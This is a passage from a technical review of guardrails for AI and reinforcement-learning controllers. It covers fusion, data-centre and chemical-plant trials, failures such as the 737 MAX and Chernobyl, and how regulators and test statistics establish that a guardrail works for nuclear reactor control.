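Ruling an action out is safer than subtracting a fixed penalty from its score, because good performance cannot outweigh an exclusion.

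However, the design uses the same forecast for both the exclusion and the score, a weakness it shares with Lim and colleagues' planner and governor. Only the fixed rules in the second step are unaffected by forecast errors, so they should cover the most serious mistakes.

In March 2025, Chatzidakis (2025) still listed validating the control loop, using a physics-based model instead of the reactor, as future work. The loop was meant to run at least once a second. A year later, the project presented load-following tests and tests with noisy and biased sensor readings. Idaho National Laboratory did not mention this design in its account of the July demonstration, so that demonstration's success on the real reactor should not count as a test of it.

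### PACMAN on the DIII-D fusion machine

Learned controllers have had much more freedom in fusion research. A tokamak uses a magnetic field to hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, in a ring. Operators can heat the plasma with particle beams or microwaves, add gas, and adjust the magnets. Instabilities can grow in milliseconds, and Andy Rothstein of Princeton University says even a very focused operator needs seconds to respond (gHale, 2026, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*).

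Princeton's PACMAN is a shared framework for running machine-learning programs on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments with it.

| Experiment | What the program could move | Time per calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning control of plasma pressure and insulating layers | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
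| Avoiding tearing modes, which disrupt the magnetic field | Direction of the microwave beams | 0.6 ms |
| Predicting bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms |
| Suppressing waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Predictive control of density and rotation | Beam power and torque, microwave power, gas | 15 ms |

The first experiment gave the AI the most authority. Its outputs set the heating commands, subject only to fixed limits that protect the machine. In the tearing-mode experiment, a neural network only estimated the probability of an instability, and ordinary rules determined the response. One microwave source turned toward the vulnerable part of the plasma when the probability rose above 10 percent, a second when it rose above 20 percent, and so on. A filter smoothed the probability so that a single bad reading would not move a source.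 According to gHale, the model gave about 200 milliseconds of warning, whereas conventional controllers detect a tearing mode only after it has started.

PACMAN checks the data entering its controllers and limits the commands they issue. The data checks include whether a temperature is above zero and whether a reading is recent. If a controller lacks data it needs, it issues no command. Fixed clamps keep each command between a minimum and a maximum, and downstream programs can reject a request. A command within the clamps' limits can still be wrong for the state of the plasma, so Rothstein and colleagues' claim that the clamps guarantee that no bad command will reach the machinery is too strong.

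If one controller requests 5 megawatts of beam power and another requests 7, PACMAN sends neither command and informs the operators. Rothstein and colleagues call this approach naive and expect to improve it. It catches only conflicts over the same equipment. Two controllers could each make a reasonable request to different equipment and together push the plasma into an unintended state.

Sending no command when something goes wrong is a questionable default. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that a later version could bring the plasma down in a controlled way. A reactor has the same problem because of xenon, so its default should be to hand over to the backup controller.

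A nuclear plant would also need tighter control over model updates than PACMAN had. Researchers could load new weights for the wave-suppression model between experimental sessions or during an experiment. Installing the first model took months, but the second took days, and Rothstein told gHale that a team could retrain a model and install the new version a week later. That speed is useful in research, but a power plant's owner would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

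All five programs ran fast enough and did useful work, which is good evidence that learned controllers can handle a real machine's sensors and timing. The evidence on the guardrails is weaker because Rothstein and colleagues do not report how often the clamps changed a command or the conflict rule blocked one.

A second group, the Luxembourg company Next Step Fusion, has given a learned program control of DIII-D's magnets. The company trained the program by reinforcement learning on a simulation of the machine. The program then turned raw magnetic readings directly into coil commands thousands of times a second. NS Energy reports nine successful plasma discharges, including some in which the controller kept the plasma in position as it changed from one mode of confinement to another. Next Step Fusion's chief executive declined to claim an improvement over conventional control before peer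 review. Even if no attempts failed, nine successes are too few to rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate as high as 28 percent, since 0.72⁹ is about 0.05.

### Why a plasma is more forgiving than a reactor core

If the heating fails or the magnetic field stops confining it, a fusion plasma cools within a fraction of a second and any fusion reactions stop. The plasma contains very little fuel at any moment and has no chain reaction that could speed up. DIII-D is also a research machine that runs in short pulses, so after a failed pulse the researchers can study the data and try again.

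A fusion reaction usually stops when its controller fails, because the conditions it needs are lost. A fission core can hold enough fuel for a year or more, and losing control does not by itself stop the chain reaction. A wrong rod movement can increase it. The control rods must be inserted to stop the reaction, and the core then needs cooling for days to remove decay heat.

Plasmas change faster and are harder to predict than the water in a reactor, so DIII-D is a demanding test of a controller's speed and accuracy. It is a poor test of the fallback, though, because ending the plasma is nearly always an option. A sudden loss of plasma can still damage a tokamak, because the plasma's heat and magnetic forces hit the walls within milliseconds, and this is a large part of why DIII-D has protective limits.

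### Google's data-centre cooling

Google used AI in its data centres first as an adviser and then as a controller. In 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators checked and applied them. The operators found this took too much effort. In August 2018, Google and DeepMind announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. The owner of a nuclear plant with a good AI adviser could feel the same pressure to remove the operators' check.

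Every five minutes, the 2018 system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It sent the best permitted combination to the data centre. DeepMind listed eight safeguards, which together cover most of the devices in this field:

- The AI estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence.
- It checked its chosen action against constraints that the operators had set, and the local control system then checked the action again against its own list.
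- The system monitored the constraints continuously and left AI control if the AI broke one.
- Constant communication linked the cloud program to the site.
- Ordinary rules for running the plant stood ready as a backup, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes.
- Operators could end AI control at any time.

Google also gave the AI a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted that this would reduce the savings. The system still cut the energy used for cooling by about 30 percent on average within months.

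The second check is the most useful feature for a nuclear plant. It ran on local equipment and used constraints that the cloud program could not change, so a fault in the cloud could not disable it. The ordinary rules were a complete backup, since they had controlled the data centres before the AI was installed and could do so indefinitely. This design is close to the Simplex architecture, although Google did not publish a proof that the backup could recover from every state the AI might reach.

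Savings in later trials were smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials by DeepMind and Google with the building-equipment company Trane at two commercial sites. The savings were about 9 and 13 percent, and the team listed satisfying constraints among the main difficulties. These figures are hard to compare with the 30 percent because the buildings and baselines differed, but they are a reason not to assume that a result will carry over to a new plant.

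Server cooling is a low-risk setting for such a trial. Temperatures change over minutes, the AI acted only every five minutes, and an overheated server can slow down or switch itself off. The results do not show how the safeguards would handle a disturbance that develops between two decisions, as the steam generator fault did in the simulations by Lim and colleagues.

### Yokogawa's distillation column

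The longest industrial trial ran for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022 at a working chemical plant. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning program run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The program adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand because conventional automatic controllers had not worked. It had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level and the product within its quality standard, while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain and snow disturbed the process by cooling the equipment.

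Yokogawa trained the program on a simulator and connected it to the plant's existing control system, which stayed in place. The company published less about its safeguards than Google did. The column stayed under control throughout the 35 days, and the product met its standard. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, adopted the program for regular use in March 2023 after about a year of operation. According to the companies, the program used about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

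That comparison might make the program look better than a comparison with a modern predictive controller would. But a year of operation is important evidence because it includes summer, winter and the gradual changes that short tests miss. The nearest equivalent in a nuclear plant would be control of feedwater and the water level in the steam generators, where the process is also slow and several variables affect each other.

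If a controller runs for a period without a serious upset, the true rate of upsets is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3 divided by the length of that period. Thirty-five days without one therefore rule out only rates above about one every 12 days. A year without one would rule out only rates above about three a year, which is more than the 2 demands a year on a reactor's protection system in the earlier example. Even a year without a serious upset in a chemical plant therefore could not show that an AI controller would leave the reactor's rate of demands unchanged.

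### The ADANES plan

Some widely reported projects have not reached this stage. In July 2026, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented plans for AI in ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, at a conference in Shanghai. In *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, Zaremba (2026) quotes a China Daily description of five layers: shared data, models of the physics, control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents and "continuous evolution". The AI would be used from design through operation and maintenance, and China is developing a platform to test the system.

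In an accelerator-driven reactor, the core cannot sustain a chain reaction without extra neutrons from a particle accelerator. Switching off the beam therefore ends the chain reaction without moving any rods, although decay heat remains. The beam switch would be an excellent final guardrail for an AI controller if it were independent of that controller. Zaremba gives no test results and does not say which equipment the AI would move or what limits would apply. "Continuous evolution" would need particular care if it means that the controller keeps changing during operation. ADANES is still a plan, so it provides no evidence that AI control is safe.

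### How much authority each AI had

| Trial | What the AI could move | What safety mainly rested on | Likely result of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUR-1 | One auxiliary rod | Separate equipment and the reactor's own safety system | Shutdown of a very small reactor |
| PACMAN | Heating, beam direction and gas, depending on the experiment | Input checks, command limits and machine protection | The plasma ends, with possible damage |
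| Google | Settings for cooling equipment | Two checks on each action and a return to ordinary rules | Overheated servers |
| Yokogawa | Valves on one distillation column | The existing control system and operators | Lost product, or worse if other protection failed |

The AI had the least authority in the only trial on a fission reactor. The controllers with more freedom ran systems that were easy to stop or that people could run without them. That was sensible, but it means nobody has yet given an AI substantial authority over a plant with the hazards of a power reactor.

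A first use in a power plant could combine the best parts of these arrangements. It would use equipment like PUR-1's to keep the AI away from the main rods and the trip settings, along with a local check and a backup that can run the plant indefinitely, as Google does. Yokogawa's trial suggests starting with a slow process and running the AI on it through every season.

The published accounts also describe no trial in which engineers deliberately sent bad commands to see whether the guardrails would stop them. PUR-1 would suit such a trial well if the auxiliary rod's full strength is known and small. The team could replace the AI with a program that tries to push the power out of its permitted range, then record which guardrail stops it and how far the power gets.

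## What limits, checks and alarms miss

A trial with deliberately bad commands would test each guardrail against the errors its designers anticipated. Other failures can defeat several guardrails at once because the guardrails share a sensor, a simulator or an assumption. Some of the clearest evidence about these failures comes from accidents that did not involve AI.

### Wrong measurements

Nearly every guardrail compares a limit with a measurement, or with a forecast based on one. If a coolant thermometer reads 3°C low, a limit of 320°C actually allows the coolant to reach 323°C. The reference governor, the barrier filter and the alarm all have this same error if they use that thermometer. An AI controller that also uses it will keep the reading on target while the coolant is 3°C too hot.

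A steady error like this is harder to deal with than random noise, because averaging 100 independent readings cuts the noise to a tenth but leaves the error unchanged. Tests with noise are therefore weak evidence of how a controller will handle a faulty sensor. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learned controllers followed their target more closely than a conventional controller, and with less control effort, as the noise on the power readings grew. That result might not hold if the readings were always 3 percent low. Chatzidakis has tested Purdue's semi-autonomous controller with a small steady bias as well as with noise.

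Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what one bad sensor can do. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one per flight. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should not have acted. The aircraft carried a replacement sensor with a faulty calibration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

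The sensor did so much damage partly because MCAS had so much control over the plane. Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

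The repaired 737 MAX has similar protections. MCAS now ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and it can push the nose down only once per event, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. The US aviation regulator also required an alert to warn pilots when the sensors disagree.

Comparing two sensors can reveal an error but not which one is wrong, so when they disagree, the safest response is to switch off MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control function. A nuclear plant cannot simply switch off its command check and leave the AI in charge. The plant needs either more sensors, so that a vote can exclude the faulty one, or a backup controller that uses different sensors.

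Even four identical sensors can all drift in the same direction, or a technician can calibrate them all with the same faulty instrument. Physically different measurements give better protection. For example, neutron detectors measure reactor power directly, while a heat balance calculates it from the coolant:

power = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

If the coolant normally warms by 30°C at full power and the outlet thermometer reads 1.5°C low, the heat balance gives 95% power while the neutron detectors show 100%. The disagreement shows that there is a fault, but not where it is. The two methods are also not fully independent, because plants routinely adjust their neutron detectors to match a heat balance. A slowly growing error in a flow meter can therefore spread to both.

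Learned detectors can look for the same kind of inconsistency. Purdue researchers tested one on PUR-1 data in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025). Their preferred model predicted the neutron count, scaled from 0 to 1, five seconds ahead. Its typical error was below 0.02 on genuine readings, even during scrams, but about 0.15 on falsified ones. However, its largest error on genuine readings was 0.66, so one large error does not prove falsification. The researchers added fixed rules that check whether the rod and neutron signals are consistent with each other.

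The false readings in that study were far from the truth, and the researchers treated very small discrepancies as harmless, which is less reasonable for a controller working 1°C from a limit. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results with a wider range of false data, including gradual drift. The data came from an Argonne sodium loop that has no reactor core. The best of four learned detectors averaged 0.785 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most scenarios, more severe falsification was only slightly easier to detect. The team therefore also examined PRO-AID, Argonne's diagnostic tool, which checks readings against conservation laws.

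A cross-check cannot detect a bias smaller than its own error, so engineers should find the largest bias that could go unnoticed and subtract it from the AI controller's operating range.

### One simulator behind several guardrails

Engineers may use the same simulator to train the AI controller, build the forecast model that checks its commands, and run the final acceptance test. If the simulator underestimates how fast a temperature rises, the controller learns to issue commands that are too aggressive, and neither the check nor the test catches the error.

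Suppose the acceptance test misses 1 in 100 of the controller's flaws, and the command check misses 1 in 100 of the bad commands that result. If their errors are independent, 1 in 10,000 flaws gets past both. The table shows the effect if some flaws come from a simulator error that the test and the check share, so that both always miss them.

| Share of flaws that come from the shared simulator | Chance of getting past both |
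|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 percent | About 1 in 900 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 100 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 10 |

Once the shared part reaches 1 percent, improving the check or the test separately is almost useless. Engineers have to reduce what they share.

Testing a model only against a simulator can greatly understate its error, as measurements from the PUR-1 reactor show. Theos and colleagues trained a fast model to reproduce a detailed simulation of neutron flux in the core. Its predictions differed from the simulation by an average of 3.62 percent, but they differed from measurements of gold foils that the team had irradiated in the reactor by an average of 17.81 percent.

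The simulator's error explains only part of this gap, since its predictions differed from the foil measurements by 6.75 percent on average. The fast model's errors also varied widely by location, reaching 70 percent near the control rods and at the edges, so the whole-core average probably hid errors that mattered at the foils' positions. A plant owner should therefore ask for measured errors where the limits apply.

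Comparing several models also helps find errors. The Argonne controller seemed sound on the simplified simulator but began to oscillate on a more detailed one. However, separately written simulators often use the same nuclear data and textbook approximations, so they can still share errors. Plant measurements do not have this problem, but nobody will push a power reactor past its limits to collect them, so the models remain least tested in the states where the guardrails matter most.

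### Harm inside the limits

A controller can damage a plant without breaking any limit. Each change of power warms or cools thick metal parts, and the repeated stress slowly cracks them. Engineers estimate the damage by adding up fractions of a part's life:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of temperature swings of one size, and N₁ is the number of swings of that size that would use up the part's life. The part reaches the end of its design life when D reaches 1.

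For example, a part might withstand 10,000 large temperature swings or a million small ones. One large swing a day uses 365/10,000, or 3.7 percent, of its life each year, so it lasts about 27 years. If an AI controller adds a small swing every ten minutes, those 52,560 swings a year use another 5.3 percent. The part then lasts about 11 years, even though the temperature never leaves its permitted range.

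France has the most relevant experience, although its reactors do not use AI controllers. EDF, their state-owned operator, lowers their output when solar and wind power are plentiful or prices are very low. These reductions came to 18 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025, and the grid operator expects they could reach 50 a year by 2030, according to S&P Global. EDF says the extra flexibility demanded of its power stations is raising maintenance costs. Le Figaro (2026) reports that more frequent changes in output could jeopardise plans to run the oldest reactors beyond 60 years, but that the French nuclear regulator sees no effect on safety.

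Plant owners can limit wear as well as temperature. A program outside the AI would count temperature swings and rod movements, and restrict the controller to slower changes once it reached a monthly limit. The AI's training should also penalize wear, or the controller will move the rods without taking wear into account. Only inspections can find damage that the formula for estimating wear does not predict.

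A controller may also run close to a limit to gain a little output. Suppose disturbances raise the temperature by more than 5°C once in ten years and by more than 1°C ten times a year. Operators who stay 5°C below a limit will cross it about once a decade. A controller that stays only 1°C below will cross the limit a hundred times as often, even if every command passes its check. The accident analysis may remain valid, since it already assumes an unfavourable starting point within the permitted range, but the next guardrail will have to act far more often than its designers expected.

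Ordinary displays may not show how much reactivity a reactor has available for load following. *FissionReady* (2026) describes a scheduler that matches the work of data centres to the power of small reactors. In a small pressurised water reactor, the reactivity available for load following falls from about 5.5 percent at the start of a fuel cycle to almost zero at the end. Two reactors at the same power may also have different amounts of xenon. After reducing power, one could return to its earlier level within the hour, while the other might lack the reactivity to overcome the xenon and have to wait for it to decay.

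*FissionReady* calculates, for each reactor, how much xenon the rods can offset at the fuel's present age. This is better than a fixed limit on power changes, but a scheduler that has the exact margin can plan to use all of it. The owner should reserve part of the margin for surprises and prevent the controller from using it. The right size for this reserve is hard to choose, and there will always be a commercial reason to shrink it.

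### Chernobyl's reactivity margin

Operators at the Chernobyl plant had a written limit on this kind of margin, but no automatic system enforced it. The limit applied to the operating reactivity margin, which was the reactivity the core would gain if operators withdrew every control rod, expressed as a number of standard rods. Below 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Soviet authorities had added these rules after an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975.

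*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the IAEA's safety advisory group, explains why the written limit gave little protection. The margin was not part of the protection system, so falling below 15 rods did not trip the reactor. A computer about 50 metres from the control console took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. At low power, operators might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, or about 170 to 250 between one value and the next. The computer also became unreliable during the test that led to the accident.

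By 1 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the margin was below its minimum. A later calculation gave a margin of eight rods at 1:22:30, just over a minute before the emergency shutdown.

The operators thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly distributed. They did not know that a low margin also made the reactor unstable. In this type of reactor, steam bubbles could raise reactivity, and the effect was stronger when few rods were in the core. A rise in power could then produce more steam, which raised the power further.

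Fully withdrawn rods also made the shutdown dangerous. A graphite section hung below the absorbing part of each rod, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod began to fall, the graphite displaced this water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose at first. Full insertion took 18 seconds. The advisory group thinks this effect was probably decisive, although nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

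An AI controller could easily make the same mistake as the Chernobyl operators. Xenon was building up after an earlier power reduction, so they had to withdraw more control rods to hold the power steady. According to Chernobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, every reactor parameter except the reactivity margin was within its authorised limits before the test. A program instructed to hold power and keep the other parameters within their limits would have had no instruction to stop withdrawing rods.

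The operators could also disable trips and alarms by connecting wires between terminals. This was bad practice, but it probably mattered less than early accounts suggested. The procedures allowed or required some of the bypasses, and INSAG-7 concludes that switching off the emergency cooling did not affect the accident. About 40 minutes before the test began, the operators blocked a trip that would have shut the reactor down once both turbines were off. According to INSAG-7, leaving that trip active might only have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

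Soviet authorities later told the advisory group that they had added a numerical display of the margin in the control room and a two-key system for bypasses. They also added absorbers to the reactor and used richer fuel to make steam bubbles less dangerous, installed new rods that removed the water beneath the graphite, and added 24 more rods that could shut the reactor down quickly.

The physical changes were probably more important, because an automatic trip at 15 rods would not have been enough. It would have enforced the limit more reliably, but the same margin could come from a few rods in useful positions or from rods that would do little in the first seconds of a shutdown. INSAG-7 therefore questions whether the margin was a suitable measure of protection at all.

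Before installing an AI controller, engineers should check, for every limit in the plant's technical specifications, whether a guardrail can measure the limited quantity in time to act. They can automate the enforcement of many limits that only operators now enforce. Other limits, such as the requirement that a standby pump be able to start, depend on tests and paperwork, so people would still have to tell the controller when it must stop.

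### Hazards nobody listed

An accident can happen even when everything works as designed, but safety analysts usually start from a list of things that can break. At the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, staff did not properly complete a transfer of rod control from automatic to manual. Power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds, and coolant pressure also rose, according to *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025).

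Mascherona and colleagues looked for such hazards with a method called STPA, in which analysts ask what would happen if each control action were missed, taken in the wrong situation, taken too early or too late, or stopped before it was finished. They found that in a handover between the AI and operators, the AI might ask for help too late or stop watching for trouble before the operator was fully in control. The operator might also take over without understanding the state of the plant. Possible causes included faulty sensor readings and gaps in the AI's training data.

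The method is useful because it does not require anything to break, but it produces many cases. Seven actions with four ways for each to go wrong give 28 cases and 378 possible pairs. Analysts can't study every combination in detail, and the method doesn't show which are likely. The accident analyses discussed earlier have a similar gap, since they treat most controller faults one at a time.

Sometimes people have already found the hazard and dismissed it. In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could raise reactivity. The chief designer told the other plants and promised design changes, but did not make them. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, but nearly all of them occurred at Chernobyl.

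An owner can reduce this risk by investigating every rejected command or failed forecast that nobody can explain, even if the plant stayed well within its limits. Physical restrictions on the AI, such as letting it move only one weak rod, are the best protection against hazards that give no warning. They do not protect against wear, misleading advice to operators or a bad handover, which can all cause harm without a large rod movement.

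### Can the owner rely on the protection system instead?

One view is that these weaknesses matter little if the protection system is sound, because it has its own sensors and fixed rules and will shut the reactor down whatever the AI does. Winther and Fredriksen's first design follows this reasoning. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) likewise emphasised that PUR-1's safety systems were "retaining full control throughout" the demonstration.

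If protection is independent of the controller, poor control may be mainly a financial problem. France's experience gives this view some support. Frequent power changes have made its reactors more expensive to maintain, but the regulator does not think they have made the reactors less safe.

The opposing view is that the controller affects how well the protection works. The controller can cause more frequent trips, which give the protection system more chances to fail, and it can also make each shutdown less effective.

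At Chernobyl, the extreme case, operators used the same rods to control the reactor and to shut it down, and the positions they chose for control severely impaired the shutdown. INSAG-7 says that this arrangement would have compromised the emergency protection even without the graphite flaw in the rods.

Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that Chernobyl's protection system was not sound or independent. A modern pressurised water reactor keeps separate shutdown rods fully withdrawn, ready to fall. However, its shutdown also relies on the control rods, and the further these are already inserted, the less reactivity they can still remove.

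The protection system can work perfectly and still not shut the reactor down by the required margin if the AI controller has already inserted the control rods too far. Suppose all the rods together can remove 7 percent reactivity, the strongest one is worth 1 percent, and a safe shutdown needs 4.5 percent. Analysts assume that the strongest rod sticks, which leaves 6 percent if the others start fully withdrawn. If the AI controller has already inserted rods worth 2 percent, only 4 percent remains, less than the 4.5 percent needed. Plants therefore limit how far control rods may be inserted at power, and those limits must also apply to the AI controller.

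The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on people as the last safeguard. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control program. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble counteracting MCAS, a group of engineers and pilots considered what a faulty sensor would do. They decided MCAS did not need a redesign because the crew could handle the problem.

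Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In one of its simulator tests in 2012, a pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites a finding by US accident investigators that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all the warnings a faulty sensor could set off. In the Lion Air crash, the sensor error that triggered MCAS also caused a false stall warning and wrong airspeed and altitude readings. The fault made the pilots' job harder when safety depended on their response, as an alarm flood does for operators in a control room.

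The case is stronger evidence against a design in which operators must rescue the plant from an AI controller than against relying on automatic protection, because a reactor trip does not need a person to diagnose anything.

The first view is convincing for PUR-1, where the AI could not reach the reactor's own rods or trip settings, but less so for a power plant in which the AI moves the main control rods. Such a plant would need equipment outside the AI to enforce the rod insertion limits, keep the plant within the starting conditions assumed in the accident analysis, and remove the AI from control if it caused too many trips. Without working equipment of this kind, a mediocre controller would be a safety issue rather than mostly an expensive nuisance, however good the protection system is.

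## How a guardrail is shown to work, and what regulators ask

A guardrail on an AI controller improves safety only if it works when needed, and the plant owner must convince a regulator that it will before relying on it. Proofs, tests with deliberate faults, statistical tests and trials at the plant each support a different part of the case.

### Proof and deliberate faults

A proof covers every possible input, so it is practical only for a small program. A rate limiter, for example, might read the present setpoint and the requested one as 12-bit numbers. Each has 4,096 possible values, so there are 4,096², or about 17 million, possible pairs. A computer that checks a million pairs a second can confirm in about 17 seconds that the output never moves too far. A neural network with 13 such inputs has about 10⁴⁷ possible input combinations, far too many to check one by one.

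The proof covers the program but not the limit typed into it, the sensors that feed it or the plant it controls. Jäger and colleagues' robot left its verified path because the real machine did not behave as the equations described.

Fault injection covers some of what the proof leaves out. Engineers simulate the plant and freeze a sensor, delay a message, jam a valve or replace the AI's command with a dangerous one. They record which guardrail acted first and how much margin remained. Testing 20 kinds of fault at ten moments in each of ten plant states takes 2,000 runs. Testing every pair of faults in the same way takes another 19,000.

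A guardrail that passes all 21,000 runs can handle the faults in those runs. The result doesn't show how likely the guardrail is to fail in normal service, because engineers chose the faults and real ones occur in different proportions.

### Counting failure-free demands

A demand is an occasion on which the guardrail has to act. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers need enough demands to bring this chance down to 0.05:

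n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claimed failure probability | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Engineers have to decide before the test how many failures they will accept. If they repair the guardrail after a failure, they have a new program and the count starts again.

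If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, one computer can run 30,000 in about seven months, and a hundred computers can run them in about two days. Three million would take the hundred computers about seven months. A real plant with two demands a year would need 15,000 years to reach 30,000, so the tests have to use a simulator. The resulting probability does not account for the simulator's own errors.

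The tests also have to use the same mix of demands as the plant. Suppose a guardrail fails in 1 in 1,000 fast disturbances and never in slow ones. If 5 percent of demands are fast, it fails in 1 in 20,000 demands overall. If engineers retrain the AI and half of the demands become fast, the failure rate rises to 1 in 2,000. Retraining the AI can therefore invalidate a statistical test of the guardrail even if the guardrail is unchanged. A proof that covers every command remains valid, and so does a separate test of fast disturbances alone.

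### Why the safety claim belongs on the guardrail

Suppose an AI controller issues one unsafe command a day and the guardrail misses 1 in 10,000 of them. An unsafe command would reach the plant about once in 27 years. Without a guardrail, the AI could issue only one unsafe command in 10,000 days to match this rate. Showing that the AI meets this rate, at 95 percent confidence, would take 30,000 days (82 years) with no unsafe commands. Testing the guardrail takes days. The comparison holds only if the guardrail does not make the same mistakes as the AI.

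Updating the AI makes its safety even harder to show. If engineers retrain it every three months, each version has at most 90 days of experience, which is only enough to support a claim that it issues less than one unsafe command in 30 days. If they stop retraining it, the earlier results remain valid only until the fuel and equipment have aged noticeably.

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Confidence may therefore have to come from the design around the AI. The regulators also warn that evidence of past performance can "quickly become obsolete" when a system adapts to new data.

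Bye says that AI engineers talk of correct answers 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Bye considers many machine-learning programs easier to validate than language models, because engineers can to some extent confirm that these programs give the same output for the same input. Repeatability makes a failure easier to investigate, but it does not show how the program will respond to an untested input.

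### Trials at the plant

An AI controller can be tested on live plant measurements without its commands being carried out. This shows whether it handles real noise and missing data and meets its deadlines, and how often the guardrail would have rejected its commands. A controller that issues one command a second would produce nearly 8 million in 90 days, but these would amount to far fewer independent tests.

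The ordinary controller also hides errors that would build up if the AI ran the plant. Suppose the AI's commands would raise power by 0.01 percentage points a minute more than they should. Each command looks harmless while the ordinary controller keeps the plant on target. With the AI in charge, power could be about 14 points too high after a day if nothing corrected the error.

The next step is to give the AI authority in stages, for example letting it move power by 1 percent, then 5 percent. The owner should decide in advance what the AI must achieve at each stage and what would return it to the previous stage. By the rule of three, the upper limit on how often an event occurs is three divided by the time observed without one. Showing that handovers to the backup occur less than once a month therefore takes three months without a handover. Showing that the AI causes less than one extra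 trip in two years takes six years without such a trip at one plant, or about seven months at ten identical plants running the same version.

Using ten plants means that one hidden fault could affect all ten, a risk the three regulators raise for AI systems installed at several reactors. Evidence from one stage applies only partly to the next, because wider limits let the AI reach states that the earlier limits excluded.

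### The Deterministic Assurance Framework

*A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control* (Ibrahim and Lim, 2025) proposes a way to turn simulator tests into evidence for a licence. A controller runs through eight fixed scenarios on a simulated pressurised water reactor and must pass four gates in each.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Time in unsafe states | Zero |
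| Transient severity score | At most 1.00 |
| Load-following index | At least 0.90 |
| Turbine overspeed | At most 5 percent |

The plant is in an unsafe state if its fuel temperature, turbine speed or grid frequency is outside its limits. The severity score combines frequency error, valve movement, valve reversals and overspeed. The load-following index falls as the gap between demanded and delivered power grows. Failing any one gate disqualifies the controller, regardless of its other results. The controller also needs a minimum average score across the scenarios, and the randomness of the AI's actions must stay within a set range.

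The scenarios include sudden load increases, noisy sensors, drifting plant properties, a chain of faults and a combination of these. Ibrahim and Lim tested a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a conventional controller and one based on fuzzy logic. They tuned the last two with an optimiser, which makes the comparison fairer than one with factory settings. The AI controller passed every gate, while the other two failed some in the chain of faults and the combined scenario.

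Fixing the gates in advance is good practice because nobody can adjust the standard after seeing the results. After retraining, engineers could also run the new version through the same fixed scenarios to see what had changed.

The results are much weaker evidence about reactor safety. The controllers moved only the turbine's steam valve, and Ibrahim and Lim set the reactivity effects of fuel and coolant temperature to zero. In their equations, moving the valve therefore doesn't affect reactor power or fuel temperature. No controller could have overheated the fuel, so zero unsafe time is no evidence that the AI would protect it.

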